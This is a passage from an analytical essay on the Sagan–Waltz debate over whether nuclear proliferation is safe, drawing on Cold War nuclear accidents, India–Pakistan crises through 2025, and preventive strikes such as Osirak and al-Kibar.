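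On 28 October, the air defence command NORAD received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating such an attack just as a real satellite came into view, and officers in the control room mistook the simulation for a real attack. They discovered the mistake only when the expected time of impact passed without an explosion.

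Three days earlier, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, had shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. His alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their aircraft thinking war might have started. An official stopped them by driving onto the runway.

Sagan found that the military did not change its procedures after the incidents at Vandenberg, Malmstrom and NORAD. Either nobody reported the danger to higher authorities or those authorities failed to recognize it. American commands repeated many of the same risky operations in October 1973, during a brief nuclear alert over the Arab–Israeli war.

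### The bomber over Thule

Sagan's best example of a backup that adds danger comes from Thule, an American air base in Greenland. In the late 1950s, after the Soviet Union developed long-range missiles, the United States built early-warning radars there and planned to launch its bombers as soon as it had warning of an attack. But if the radar link went dead, commanders would not know whether the link had failed or a Soviet warhead had destroyed the station. NORAD therefore installed sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion by radio. Strategic Air Command wanted its own source of warning, so it also kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead. The bomber carried thermonuclear bombs because it was part of the airborne alert force.

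If the bomber had crashed on the base and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar link would have gone dead, the sensors would have indicated a nuclear explosion, and the crew would have stopped answering. One accident would have produced signs of a Soviet attack from three supposedly independent sources. In the Tampa incident, officers realized their mistake because nothing blew up, but an accidental explosion at Thule would have seemed to confirm an attack. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or at the command's headquarters had imagined this.

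On 21 January 1968, a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but did not set off a nuclear explosion. Engineers had designed the bombs to make a nuclear explosion unlikely in a crash, so the accident is also evidence that some safeguards work. Civilian officials cancelled the airborne alert that year, after a series of bomber crashes, but Strategic Air Command kept planning to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

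### Why new nuclear states might do worse

These accidents happened in the richest nuclear state. Sagan gave five reasons to expect more of them in newer ones.

Poorer states have less money to spend on safety devices and careful design. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's planned bomb would have contained so much weapon-grade uranium that it was always on the verge of going off, and one inspector suggested that a fall from a desk might detonate it.

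Secrecy makes this worse because a government that hides its nuclear programme from the world also hides it from people at home who might question its safety. Such a government also usually can't carry out the full-scale nuclear tests that engineers need to develop safer designs. South African engineers judged that their first, untested device could not meet the safety standards they were then drawing up.

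New nuclear rivals are often neighbours, which leaves them little time to check an alarm. In the age of bombers, American and Soviet leaders had many hours to find out whether a warning was real. Long-range missiles cut this to about thirty minutes, and it fell below ten only in the 1970s, when missile submarines began to patrol near their coasts. By then both countries had decades of experience, whereas India and Pakistan had to start with short warning times.

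A government so close to its enemy may also fear that one strike will kill everyone able to order retaliation. It can guard against this through predelegation, authorizing subordinates in advance to use the weapons if they lose contact with their leaders. Optimists expected new nuclear states to avoid predelegation because their rulers would be too afraid of coups and disobedience.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, but Saddam Hussein gave senior officers of his Special Security Organization authority over 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads. He ordered them to fire at Israel if they believed that Israel or the American-led coalition had attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. They might conclude this from what they saw, or because they had lost all contact with the capital.

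Two incidents in the war suggest how such orders could go wrong. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra. The explosion was so large that Soviet and Israeli officials, who saw it by satellite, asked Washington whether the United States had used a nuclear weapon. Later, a British soldier who saw another huge blast announced over an open radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". The coalition was also bombing Iraq's communications, so the officers could have lost touch with Baghdad without any nuclear attack.

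They did not fire. Both explosions were hundreds of kilometres from Baghdad, so neither met the condition in their orders. The Iraqi case is good evidence against the optimists' claim that a ruler who fears his own officers will never predelegate authority to fire, but much weaker evidence that officers with that authority will use it by mistake.

Sagan's last reason was political unrest. Waltz had asked why rivals in a struggle for power would start using nuclear weapons: "Who would they aim at?" Sagan replied that they might cause an explosion without aiming at anyone. Rival factions could fight over a storage site, or a disgruntled worker could tamper with equipment. In 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power station in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran its safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

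Unrest can also make governments rush nuclear tests. In 1961 France hurried a test in Algeria to keep the device away from rebellious troops. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China, because he thought the nuclear programme needed a public success to protect it from radicals. Both tests ended without disaster, and they are fair examples of what a new nuclear state may do, because France and China had each tested a first bomb only a year or two earlier.

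### Was it safety or luck?

No accident or false alarm has yet caused a nuclear war, and India's mistaken launch of a missile into Pakistan in 2022 did not lead to war. Waltz took the lack of accidental nuclear war as a sign that governments can control their weapons. Sagan compared the Cold War to a walk across thin ice. He argued that two countries making it across once did not mean that others could, or that the same two could keep doing it.

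One way to judge between them is to ask what stopped each incident from becoming worse. Good design and spare time explain some of the escapes, but not all. At Thule, it was largely the design of the bombs. In the Tampa incident, officers had time to wait and see whether there was an explosion, and the United States could let them wait because one missile would not have destroyed its ability to retaliate. At Duluth, an official in a car stopped the mistake from going further, and at Malmstrom the outcome depended on the restraint of the same officers who had broken the rules. At Vandenberg, the Americans did nothing to prevent a misunderstanding, and Soviet intelligence either missed the launch or drew the right conclusion from it.

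If each of the 60 near misses on Baum and his colleagues' list had carried a 5 per cent chance of turning into nuclear war, the world would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all. At 1 per cent each, it would have had about a 55 per cent chance. The absence of nuclear war is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that all 60 were very close calls, but it is consistent with a risk per incident that few people would accept.

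Perrow's theory predicts that serious accidents will happen, but not how often. It fits an arsenal that would have one every fifty years or one every thousand. If the rate were one every thousand years, Waltz could accept the theory and still think the bomb worth having.

Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* (2023), thinks people give skill too much credit for the good record with nuclear weapons. She follows the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas in attributing it partly to luck. In 1961 two hydrogen bombs fell over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and she writes that they "probably should have detonated". In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and later said that his country was lucky to have had him on shift. Weiner thinks another officer would probably have started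 a nuclear war by reporting an attack. That is too strong, since his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and their own officer would have told them the attack was real.

### Accidents and decisions

Waltz's side could draw on a distinction Schelling made in 1960: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident leads to war only if somebody responds by attacking. Survivable weapons make such an attack less likely, because a state that has them can wait before responding, and its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty response.

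Schelling therefore distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. His example was the airborne alert. Keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more crashes, but those bombers would survive an attack on their bases, so the president would be under less pressure to act on an uncertain warning. Thule complicates his argument, because the crash there could have looked like an attack.

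The yearly risk of accidental war is *r* × *d*, where *r* is the number of serious accidents and alarms in a year and *d* is the chance that one of them leads somebody to launch. For example, using invented figures, a large, secure arsenal might have one alarm a year and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it leads to a launch, which makes the yearly risk 0.01 per cent. A small, exposed arsenal might have one alarm in ten years but a 1 in 100 chance of launching, which makes the risk 0.1 per cent, ten times higher. Schelling had the same worry. He wrote that having fewer weapons may mean fewer accidents, but a force too weak to survive an attack makes both its owner and its enemy jumpy. He also pointed out that good communications and control cost money, which supports Sagan's point about poor states.

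Knopf argues that a government may strike first even if some enemy weapons would survive. Waltz had called the advantage of striking first "insignificant if the cost of gaining it is half a dozen cities". That is true for a government that expects peace if it holds back, but one that expects to lose twelve cities by waiting may see a first strike as a way to save six. The inequality for pre-emptive attack, *p* > *S*/*D*, implies that it would gain by striking once it thought an enemy attack more than 50 per cent likely. If the strike could destroy two-thirds of the enemy's weapons, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. This reasoning applies more strongly to small arsenals, because an attacker can hope to destroy a large share of ten or twenty warheads.

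Schelling's distinction also depends on who makes the decision. The distinction is comforting if the president decides, with advisers and some time to think. But the Malmstrom officers had arranged to be able to decide for themselves, and Saddam Hussein had delegated the decision to men whose only information might have been that a telephone line was dead.

### Are small arsenals easier to control?

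In 1996 and 1997, a group of younger optimists answered Sagan with arguments about how nuclear forces are run. In *Less Is More*, Jordan Seng argued that minor nuclear states have an advantage in command and control because they have few weapons. They can hide and move these weapons, so they don't need the elaborate warning networks and rapid launch procedures that made the superpowers' forces so complex. A leader with ten warheads can also personally choose the people in charge of them. In Perrow's terms, such a force is simpler and more loosely coupled, so normal accident theory itself implies that it should be safer.

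David Karl pointed out that neither of the two rivalries he had studied had produced a full-scale war, though both should have supported the pessimists' theory. The Soviet–Chinese border fighting of 1969 should have been a fairly easy test for the theory to pass, and India and Pakistan should have been among the least likely places for a nuclear peace.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, replied to both men in *Neooptimists and the enduring problem of nuclear proliferation* (1997). He argued that organizational and psychological failings would upset the optimists' predictions in small nuclear states too. He had already objected that a theory of deterrence could be right 99.5 per cent of the time and still not make proliferation safe. If each of a hundred serious crises had a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war would be about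 39 per cent, and two peaceful rivalries are not enough evidence to rule out a risk of that size.

Feaver's main objection was that every nuclear state, however small, faces what he called the always/never dilemma. Leaders want their weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off when they don't. If only the ruler can give the order, which Feaver called "assertive" control, an enemy may disable the whole force by killing him. If many officers can give it, which he called "delegative" control, one of them may launch by mistake. A small force makes it easier for Seng's leader to supervise his officers, but it doesn't make him harder to kill.

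Suppose a state delegates control of ten warheads to ten commanders, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of launching without good reason. The chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent a year, or 39 per cent over fifty years. Suppose that, in return, delegation raises the chance of retaliating from 10 per cent to 60 per cent after the leaders are dead.

By Waltz's reasoning, that is a bad trade-off. A 10 per cent chance of retaliation deters any attacker whose losses would be more than nine times its gains, and he thought the losses from nuclear retaliation would be far greater than that. A government that shared his optimism about deterrence would therefore have good reason to keep tight control of its weapons and accept that it might fail to retaliate. But Saddam Hussein evidently didn't find a small chance of retaliation reassuring, and Sagan was worried about rulers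 like him.

### Safe weapons and ready weapons

Sagan agreed with Seng more than the titles of their articles suggest, since he also admired small arsenals whose owners store the weapons' parts separately. A warhead in pieces can't go off by accident, and an officer who has only one piece can't launch it. Sagan thought most safety problems would stay dormant as long as new nuclear states kept their weapons this way. But he doubted that they would, and said their good record so far was probably "only the lull before the storm". He was even wary of giving them American safety technology, in case it persuaded them that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert.

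Disassembled weapons can still deter, since retaliation a week later would still destroy the attacker's cities. But the parts and the people who assemble them have to survive that week. A government that fears an attack will want to assemble its weapons in a crisis, when false alarms are most dangerous, and its rival may see this as preparation for a first strike. Taking the weapons apart again may be hard because, as Schelling noticed, when both sides are on high alert, each has reason to fear being the first to relax.

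The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications) reduces the problem to timing. Every nuclear state that means to use its weapons must at some point remove the safeguards and give whoever holds the weapons the ability to fire them. A state can therefore look very safe in peacetime and become much less safe within hours. Electronic locks on the warheads don't solve this, because they can only delay a determined user.

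In 1992 Feaver had tried to predict which states would hand over control early. He expected delegation where leaders felt vulnerable to a sudden attack, and where civilians firmly controlled the armed forces, presumably because they could trust their officers. He had little data to test this. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, tested it on India and Pakistan and found the opposite pattern for civilian control. Pakistan, where the army has often ruled, delegated more than India, where civilians have kept the army out of politics. How threatened each country felt did not explain the difference well.

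Arceneaux's finding favours Sagan over Seng, because it suggests that how a country controls its weapons depends more on who holds power at home than on what would be safest. But the finding covers only two countries, and Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, still described detailed research on the question as scarce.

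## 1998–2026: India and Pakistan as the test case

The long peace between Washington and Moscow could not settle the debate, because Sagan could answer that two rich, experienced governments had been lucky. India and Pakistan were a harder test. They share a border, so a missile would take only minutes to arrive, and their arsenals are small. They fought three wars between 1947 and 1971, and both claim Kashmir, where a ceasefire line called the Line of Control separates the parts each holds. Pakistan's army has often ruled the country, and it keeps control of security policy even when civilians are in office. Sagan expected trouble under these conditions, so if deterrence worked here, Waltz could reasonably say it would work almost anywhere.

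Waltz and Sagan both accepted India and Pakistan as a test case, and added a chapter on them to the 2003 edition of their book. Waltz maintained that nuclear states can fight only limited wars with each other. Sagan, according to The National Interest's reviewer, thought India and Pakistan would someday fight a conflict in which one of them used nuclear weapons. A full-scale invasion would have refuted Waltz's claim. Sagan's prediction had no date, so peaceful years can't quite refute it, though each one makes a very high risk less plausible.

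India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan announced six tests of its own on 28 and 30 May. The tests changed less than they seemed to, because both countries had been able to assemble a bomb at short notice since the late 1980s, according to the political scientist S. Paul Kapur (2005) in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, met his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, in Lahore, and they signed a declaration on preventing conflict. Waltz would have expected such a step. But the Pakistani army had begun preparing an attack before winter set in, as the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) recounts in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*.

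### Kargil, 1999

That spring, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control near the town of Kargil and occupied heights above the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. Kapur writes that they took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. Pakistan said the troops were Kashmiri militants. Indian intelligence then recorded telephone calls between the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and a senior general at home. The calls showed that the army had planned and carried out the operation. How much Sharif knew is still unclear. Sumit Ganguly, in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, thinks Sharif had some inkling of the plan but may not have grasped its scale.

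Indian infantry had to attack uphill, at 14,000 feet or higher. The air force joined on 26 May, with orders not to cross the Line of Control, even though this left its pilots more exposed to ground fire. At the end of the month Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", which most observers took as a veiled nuclear threat. On 4 July President Clinton told Sharif to withdraw, and the fighting ended later that month. It had killed more than 1,000 soldiers, enough to meet the usual scholarly definition of a war.

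Waltz expected any fighting over disputed land to stay small, and he had never claimed that nuclear weapons protect such land. The fighting at Kargil did stay small. India had two strike corps in Punjab ready to attack but did not send them into Pakistan. In 1965, when Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir, the Indian army had invaded Pakistan itself and reached the outskirts of Lahore. But Kargil is hard to reconcile with Waltz's wider view that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious, because Pakistan's generals attacked less than a year after the country tested its own.

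Sagan's account fits the planning better. The officers found a clever way to seize some mountains but gave little thought to what would follow. They counted on foreign support, but even China advised them to withdraw. But Ganguly doubts that soldiers are the main problem. Civilian leaders approved Pakistan's first war over Kashmir, and in 1965 the civilian foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, goaded the military ruler into fighting.

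### Two attacks that India did not answer

On 13 December 2001, gunmen attacked India's parliament while it was in session. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and sent at least half a million troops towards the border. Pakistan mobilized too, and for months nearly a million soldiers faced one another. In May 2002 another attack killed more than thirty people at an Indian army camp, most of them soldiers' wives and children. India still did not invade, and in October it began withdrawing its troops. Although there was no war, Sood estimates that the mobilization cost about $1.5 billion and caused 798 casualties.

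Waltz would have predicted this restraint. Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, later said that he and his colleagues were fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border, but doubted it would actually use them. That is close to Waltz's rule that a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter. But India had other reasons to wait. Its reserves took more than a month to reach the border, by which time Pakistan's were in place, and the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Ganguly replies that a shortage of fast, well-equipped troops may explain why India made no quick raids, but not why it held back from a larger war in May, when the army was in position.

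On 26 November 2008, ten Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen landed in Mumbai by boat and killed 174 people over three days. India again did not attack. Some of the people Sood spoke to who had been in Delhi at the time thought Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India. Others thought India held back because it could not hit Lashkar's leaders without killing bystanders.

The Mumbai attack also led to the kind of false alarm that Sagan had found in American archives. During the attack, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, who threatened imminent military action. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, write that the caller was an al-Qaeda operative in a Pakistani jail. Moeed Yusuf, who was later Pakistan's national security adviser, takes his country's side on disputed points, but this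 story reflects badly on Pakistan. The armed forces prepared for an Indian attack, and hours passed before the American secretary of state confirmed that the call was a hoax. Pakistan could wait that long because it was expecting Indian aircraft, and nobody had to decide within minutes whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

### India begins to strike back

In September 2016, gunmen killed nineteen soldiers at an Indian army camp at Uri, in Kashmir. Ten days later India sent five teams across the Line of Control to attack militants' staging posts. Both armies had made such raids before, but Narendra Modi's government announced this one. Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place, which gave it a reason not to retaliate.

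The next crisis went further. On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber killed more than forty Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama in Kashmir. Twelve days later, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a Jaish training camp at Balakot, in Pakistan proper, where India had not struck since 1971. Pakistan retaliated with its own aircraft the following day. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistan's pilots had orders to drop their weapons 500 yards from Indian military targets, to show that they could have hit them. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. The Indian Air Force later admitted that its air defences had shot down one of its own helicopters the same morning.

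India then threatened to fire missiles. Pakistan let it be known that its National Command Authority, which decides on the use of nuclear weapons, had met. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that his staff needed a few hours to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration in this account. Pakistan announced on 28 February that it would release the pilot, and the crisis ended.

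If Pompeo is even roughly right, India and Pakistan misread each other's preparations, as Sagan had warned nuclear governments would. No one has shown that either moved closer to using nuclear weapons, and both took a way out when someone telephoned to offer one. Waltz expected that willingness to stop, but nothing in his theory ensures that someone will make the call.

### The missile of March 2022

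On 9 March 2022, during a quiet period, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and landed near Mian Channu, some 120 kilometres inside Pakistan, without killing anyone. India admitted the launch two days later. The Indian Air Force blamed three officers for departing from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them.

India's accidental launch of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan closely fits Sagan's argument, including the punishment of the operators. India and Pakistan had agreed in 2005 to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover this launch, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and nobody had planned to fire it. Waltz was right that such an accident need not start a war. Pakistani officers saw a single missile arrive in peacetime, so they could wait without much risk.

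The earlier formula for accidental war was *r* × *d*, where *r* is the rate of serious accidents and *d* is the chance that an accident leads somebody to attack. The launch is evidence about *r*, but it provides little evidence about *d*, because *d* must be much higher in a crisis. On the evening of 27 February 2019, Pakistan was expecting Indian missiles and had chosen the targets it would hit in return. The same mistake that night could easily have started an exchange of conventional missiles.

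### May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a resort in Kashmir. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in 25 minutes, including the headquarters of Lashkar and Jaish in Pakistan's Punjab province. India told Pakistan that it had avoided military targets and that its strikes were over. Pakistan said that the strikes had killed 31 civilians and that it had shot down five Indian aircraft, a number India disputes.

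For three nights the two sides fired drones and missiles at each other while their pilots stayed in their own airspace. On the last night Pakistan claimed to have hit 26 targets, and India struck nine military airfields across Pakistan, including Chaklala in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. Bunn calls this the first large-scale air combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states.

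On 8 May the American vice-president, JD Vance, called the war "fundamentally none of our business". About a day later, after alarming intelligence and reports that Pakistan's National Command Authority was to meet, he and the secretary of state were telephoning both governments. Pakistan's defence minister said the Authority had not met, and Yusuf and Zeb write that the prime minister had called a meeting and then cancelled it. A ceasefire began on the afternoon of 10 May, though India denies that the Americans arranged it.

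Neither army invaded, and neither government made an open nuclear threat. The conflict therefore supports Waltz's claim that invading a nuclear state's homeland would be "too risky to contemplate". But India did fire missiles at Pakistani air bases, which a government deterred by a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear war would have hesitated to do. Bunn warns that conventional and nuclear forces sometimes share bases and communications, so a conventional attack on them can look like an attempt to destroy the nuclear force. India evidently thought the chance of a nuclear reply was tiny as long as it kept its troops at home. It was right on this occasion, though it could not have known how Pakistani officers would interpret each strike.

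India's leaders have also come to accept more risk. A government will take greater risks if it expects to suffer for doing nothing, and Modi made inaction politically harder for himself by publicizing the 2016 raid and campaigning on the 2019 strike. Two days after the ceasefire, he said India had only paused its operation and would treat terrorism as an act of war. After India suspended the two countries' river-sharing treaty, Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to divert its water as an act of war.

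### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 Glenn Snyder, from whom Waltz borrowed the "balance of resolve", described what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. If two enemies believe that neither would dare to start an all-out nuclear war, they have less reason to avoid smaller conflicts. Nearly everyone who wrote about Kargil cited the paradox. Waltz himself wrote that nuclear weapons "tempt countries to fight small wars", and he called the result an "imperfect peace" in the title of his essay on the subject.

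Kapur noticed that these writers used the paradox to explain Kargil in two opposite ways. Some said the two countries fight because nobody expects a small war to turn nuclear, and others said they fight because everybody fears it might. He thought the original paradox did not fit South Asia at all.

Two probabilities make his reasoning easier to follow: the chance *s* that a small clash turns nuclear, and the chance *f* that a full-scale war does. In Cold War Europe, NATO feared that the Soviet Union would invade if *f* was low, because its stronger army could then win without a nuclear war. NATO tried to raise *f* by stationing troops and short-range nuclear weapons in the path of an invasion.

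Pakistan, by contrast, has the weaker army. Kapur cites an estimate that within six weeks India could field about 28 divisions against Pakistan's 21. If *f* were low, India could respond to an incursion by invading, so Pakistan would be foolish to attempt one. To gain from a small attack, Pakistan needs *s* to be low, so that the attack is fairly safe, and *f* to be high, so that India does not dare respond with its whole army.

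Suppose India values a successful invasion at 1 and a nuclear war at minus 1,000. India then holds back if *f* is above about 0.1 per cent. With *f* at 5 per cent and *s* at 0.01 per cent, Pakistan can seize a few mountain posts and expect a limited reply. If *f* fell to 0.05 per cent, invading would be worth the risk to India, and Pakistan would have to refrain from such seizures. Kapur therefore expected a *more* stable nuclear balance to bring less violence, and some calm did follow 2002.

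The years since 2016 fit less well. Indian officers had drawn their own lesson from Pakistan's attack. "Kargil showed the way," the former army chief V. P. Malik told Kapur, meaning that India too could fight a limited war without a nuclear one. Kapur reported this growing confidence in 2005 and thought it might help restrain Pakistan. Some years later India, the stronger side, began a series of strikes, each larger than the last, because it thought nuclear escalation unlikely. This is quite close to Snyder's original paradox, with India in the Soviet role.

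### Smaller wars, but more of them?

Ganguly and Kapur debate the effects of nuclear weapons at length in *India, Pakistan, and the Bomb*. Ganguly bases his assessment on how the crises ended, while Kapur focuses on how they began.

Kapur's best evidence comes from interviews. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister in 1989, told him that Pakistan's new nuclear capacity may have led its leaders to conclude that they could back a low-level uprising in Kashmir, because India could not answer with a conventional war. Foreign governments, alarmed by the nuclear danger, might then take up the dispute. Through the 1990s Pakistan armed and trained militants to fight in Kashmir, and after the 1998 tests it sent its own soldiers there.

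Ganguly thinks the timing may be misleading. The Soviet war in Afghanistan ended in the same years, which freed Pakistan's military resources for Kashmir, and Kashmiris rebelled in 1989 because India had governed them badly. These explanations account well for the insurgency, but less well for why regular troops crossed the Line of Control in 1999. Bhutto was speaking fifteen years later about what others "may" have concluded. Ganguly concedes that the bomb may well have emboldened Pakistan. Kapur agrees that fear of nuclear war held India back, since Pakistan would not have benefited from its boldness without that fear. So both can be right, and the bomb may have made crises in South Asia more frequent and wars smaller.

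The bomb does the most good where it prevents very large wars, but Ganguly points out that India and Pakistan's earlier wars mostly had limited aims and killed relatively few people. Suppose, to use invented figures, that without the bomb they would fight every 25 years and lose 20,000 people each time, or 800 a year, and that with it they fight every ten years and lose 1,000 each time, or 100 a year. The bomb then saves 700 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 20 million people, a yearly chance of one above about 1 in 29,000 would outweigh that saving.

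### Why Pakistan's bombs deterred more than India's

Waltz's argument does not readily explain why, in 1999, Pakistan's nuclear weapons seem to have kept the Indian army out of Pakistan while India's did not keep the Pakistani army out of Kargil. Vipin Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace?*, attributes the difference to what he calls nuclear posture, meaning a state's plans for using its weapons and its arrangements for controlling them.

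India plans to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, a posture Narang calls "assured retaliation". Before 1998, Pakistan had a "catalytic" posture, designed to bring the United States into a crisis on Pakistan's side. In 1998 it switched to "asymmetric escalation", threatening to use nuclear weapons first if India attacked with conventional forces. India's posture stayed the same, so Narang could compare the rivalry before and after Pakistan's change. He found that the new posture deterred India better but also let Pakistan pursue its aims more aggressively, so crises became more frequent and more intense.

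*Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, Narang's Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, describes two ways the threat works. Pakistan's leaders might order a nuclear strike on invading troops fairly early in a war, probably on Pakistani soil, or a local commander might fire before they gave the order. Narang argued that to make this believable, Pakistan has to pass weapons and some authority to the officers who would use them, probably with locks they could bypass. He thought this raised the risk of theft, accident and unauthorized use, especially in a crisis. He also suggested that terrorists might attack India to make Pakistan bring its weapons out of storage.

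Yusuf and Zeb describe a calmer arrangement, in which Pakistan keeps its weapons off alert and would have to take several steps before it could fire one. No public evidence shows that it began those steps in any crisis they studied. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Narang's main worry is how quickly Pakistan could assemble and distribute weapons once war looked likely.

If Narang is right, a few survivable weapons may be enough to deter a nuclear attack but not a stronger conventional army. To deter that army, a state must also convince its enemy that it would use nuclear weapons first, and the arrangements that make this threat convincing are the ones Sagan feared. Indian strategists discussed "Cold Start", a plan for quick, shallow attacks that would not provoke a nuclear response. Pakistan then went beyond a few well-hidden bombs and developed the Nasr, a nuclear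 missile with a range of only 70 kilometres. Waltz could fairly answer that Kargil was disputed territory and that he never expected a nuclear arsenal to stop terrorists.

He would also find some help in the earlier history. Ganguly quotes the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam, who observed in 1993 that India sent its army across the ceasefire line in 1965 but not in 1990, when Pakistan again sent in large numbers of fighters. In 1990 Pakistan was still eight years from changing its posture, and neither country had openly tested a weapon that it could use in war. Perhaps the possibility of a bomb was enough to deter India. Part of Narang's 2010 brief is also out of date. It called limited retaliation futile and anything larger "simply off the table", but India has since retaliated three times. Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first has at most deterred an invasion.

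### The rivalry without the bomb

Ganguly (2009), in *Toward Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, concluded that the crises of 1999 and 2001–02 would have ended in full-scale war without nuclear weapons. He may be right, but the claim cannot be tested directly. The closest comparison is the same rivalry before either country had nuclear weapons, and too much else has changed since then. For instance, American officials helped calm most of the crises after 1998, largely because they feared a nuclear war, so it is impossible to say how much of the restraint came from deterrence between the two countries and how much from American involvement. Statistical studies compare many pairs of states instead, but few other pairs resemble India and Pakistan.

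India and Pakistan fought no war between 1971 and 1999, and for more than half of that time neither could have assembled a bomb at short notice, so at least some of the peace had other causes. The record since 1998 is too short to show that the risk of nuclear war is small. If each of the six crises had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the two countries would still have had about a 53 per cent chance of avoiding one.

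## 1981–2026: can a new arsenal survive its early years and stay hidden?

India and Pakistan both built the bomb without either attacking the other's unfinished programme, though India came close. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Indira Gandhi approved a plan in the 1980s to destroy Pakistan's plant at Kahuta, which enriched uranium (a process that makes reactor fuel or, taken further, bomb material). India called off the raid at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation.

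Waltz's argument applies once a state has a survivable force. A government must first get through several years in which a rival might still destroy the programme. It must then hide its weapons from enemies whose sensors keep improving.

### What the raid on Osirak achieved

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iranian aircraft had bombed it the previous September but did little damage. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. For years it was the standard example of a preventive attack that worked.

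Using Iraqi sources that became available later, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how to run a better-suited reactor later, out of sight of inspectors, and did not intend to make plutonium for bombs there. After the raid, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the work. By 1991 Iraq was close to building a bomb.

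Defenders of Israel's 1981 strike can fairly reply that Iraq never got a nuclear weapon. But that was largely because Saddam's invasion of Kuwait provoked an American-led bombing campaign, which nobody could have counted on in 1981. It is also impossible to know whether he would have started a weapons programme without the Israeli strike, since he was already at war with Iran.

A preventive strike can succeed militarily and still leave the attacker less safe, which Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, calls the preventive war paradox. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country left alone has a 40 per cent chance of getting a bomb in ten years' time. A raid delays the bomb by five years but makes the government so determined that the chance rises to 70 per cent. Over the next twenty years, the attacker would face that bomb for an average of 4 years if it does nothing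 and 3.5 years if it strikes. Over thirty years, the averages are 8 and 10.5. The raid looks worthwhile to anyone planning less than about 22 years ahead.

The delay seems to last longer when the programme is young. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. President Bush had declined to order a US strike because he thought it would be easy but would cause "severe blowback". Few leaders condemned Israel. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and there is no public evidence that it built another reactor before civil war broke out in 2011.

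One explanation, from Braut-Hegghammer's brief, is that a country with a single plant and foreign suppliers may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A country that can already make its own bomb material can rebuild quickly, and an attack gives its leaders a stronger reason to want a deterrent. She wrote in 2011 that attacking Iran might lead it to build a bomb sooner.

### North Korea gets through

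In 1994, after inspectors found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants, American officials considered bombing the plants. William Perry, then the defence secretary, later said they were "prepared to risk a war". They held back partly because they expected a war to be too destructive, since North Korea had a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul. North Korea froze its main reactor under a deal called the Agreed Framework, but the deal broke down in 2002, and the country tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

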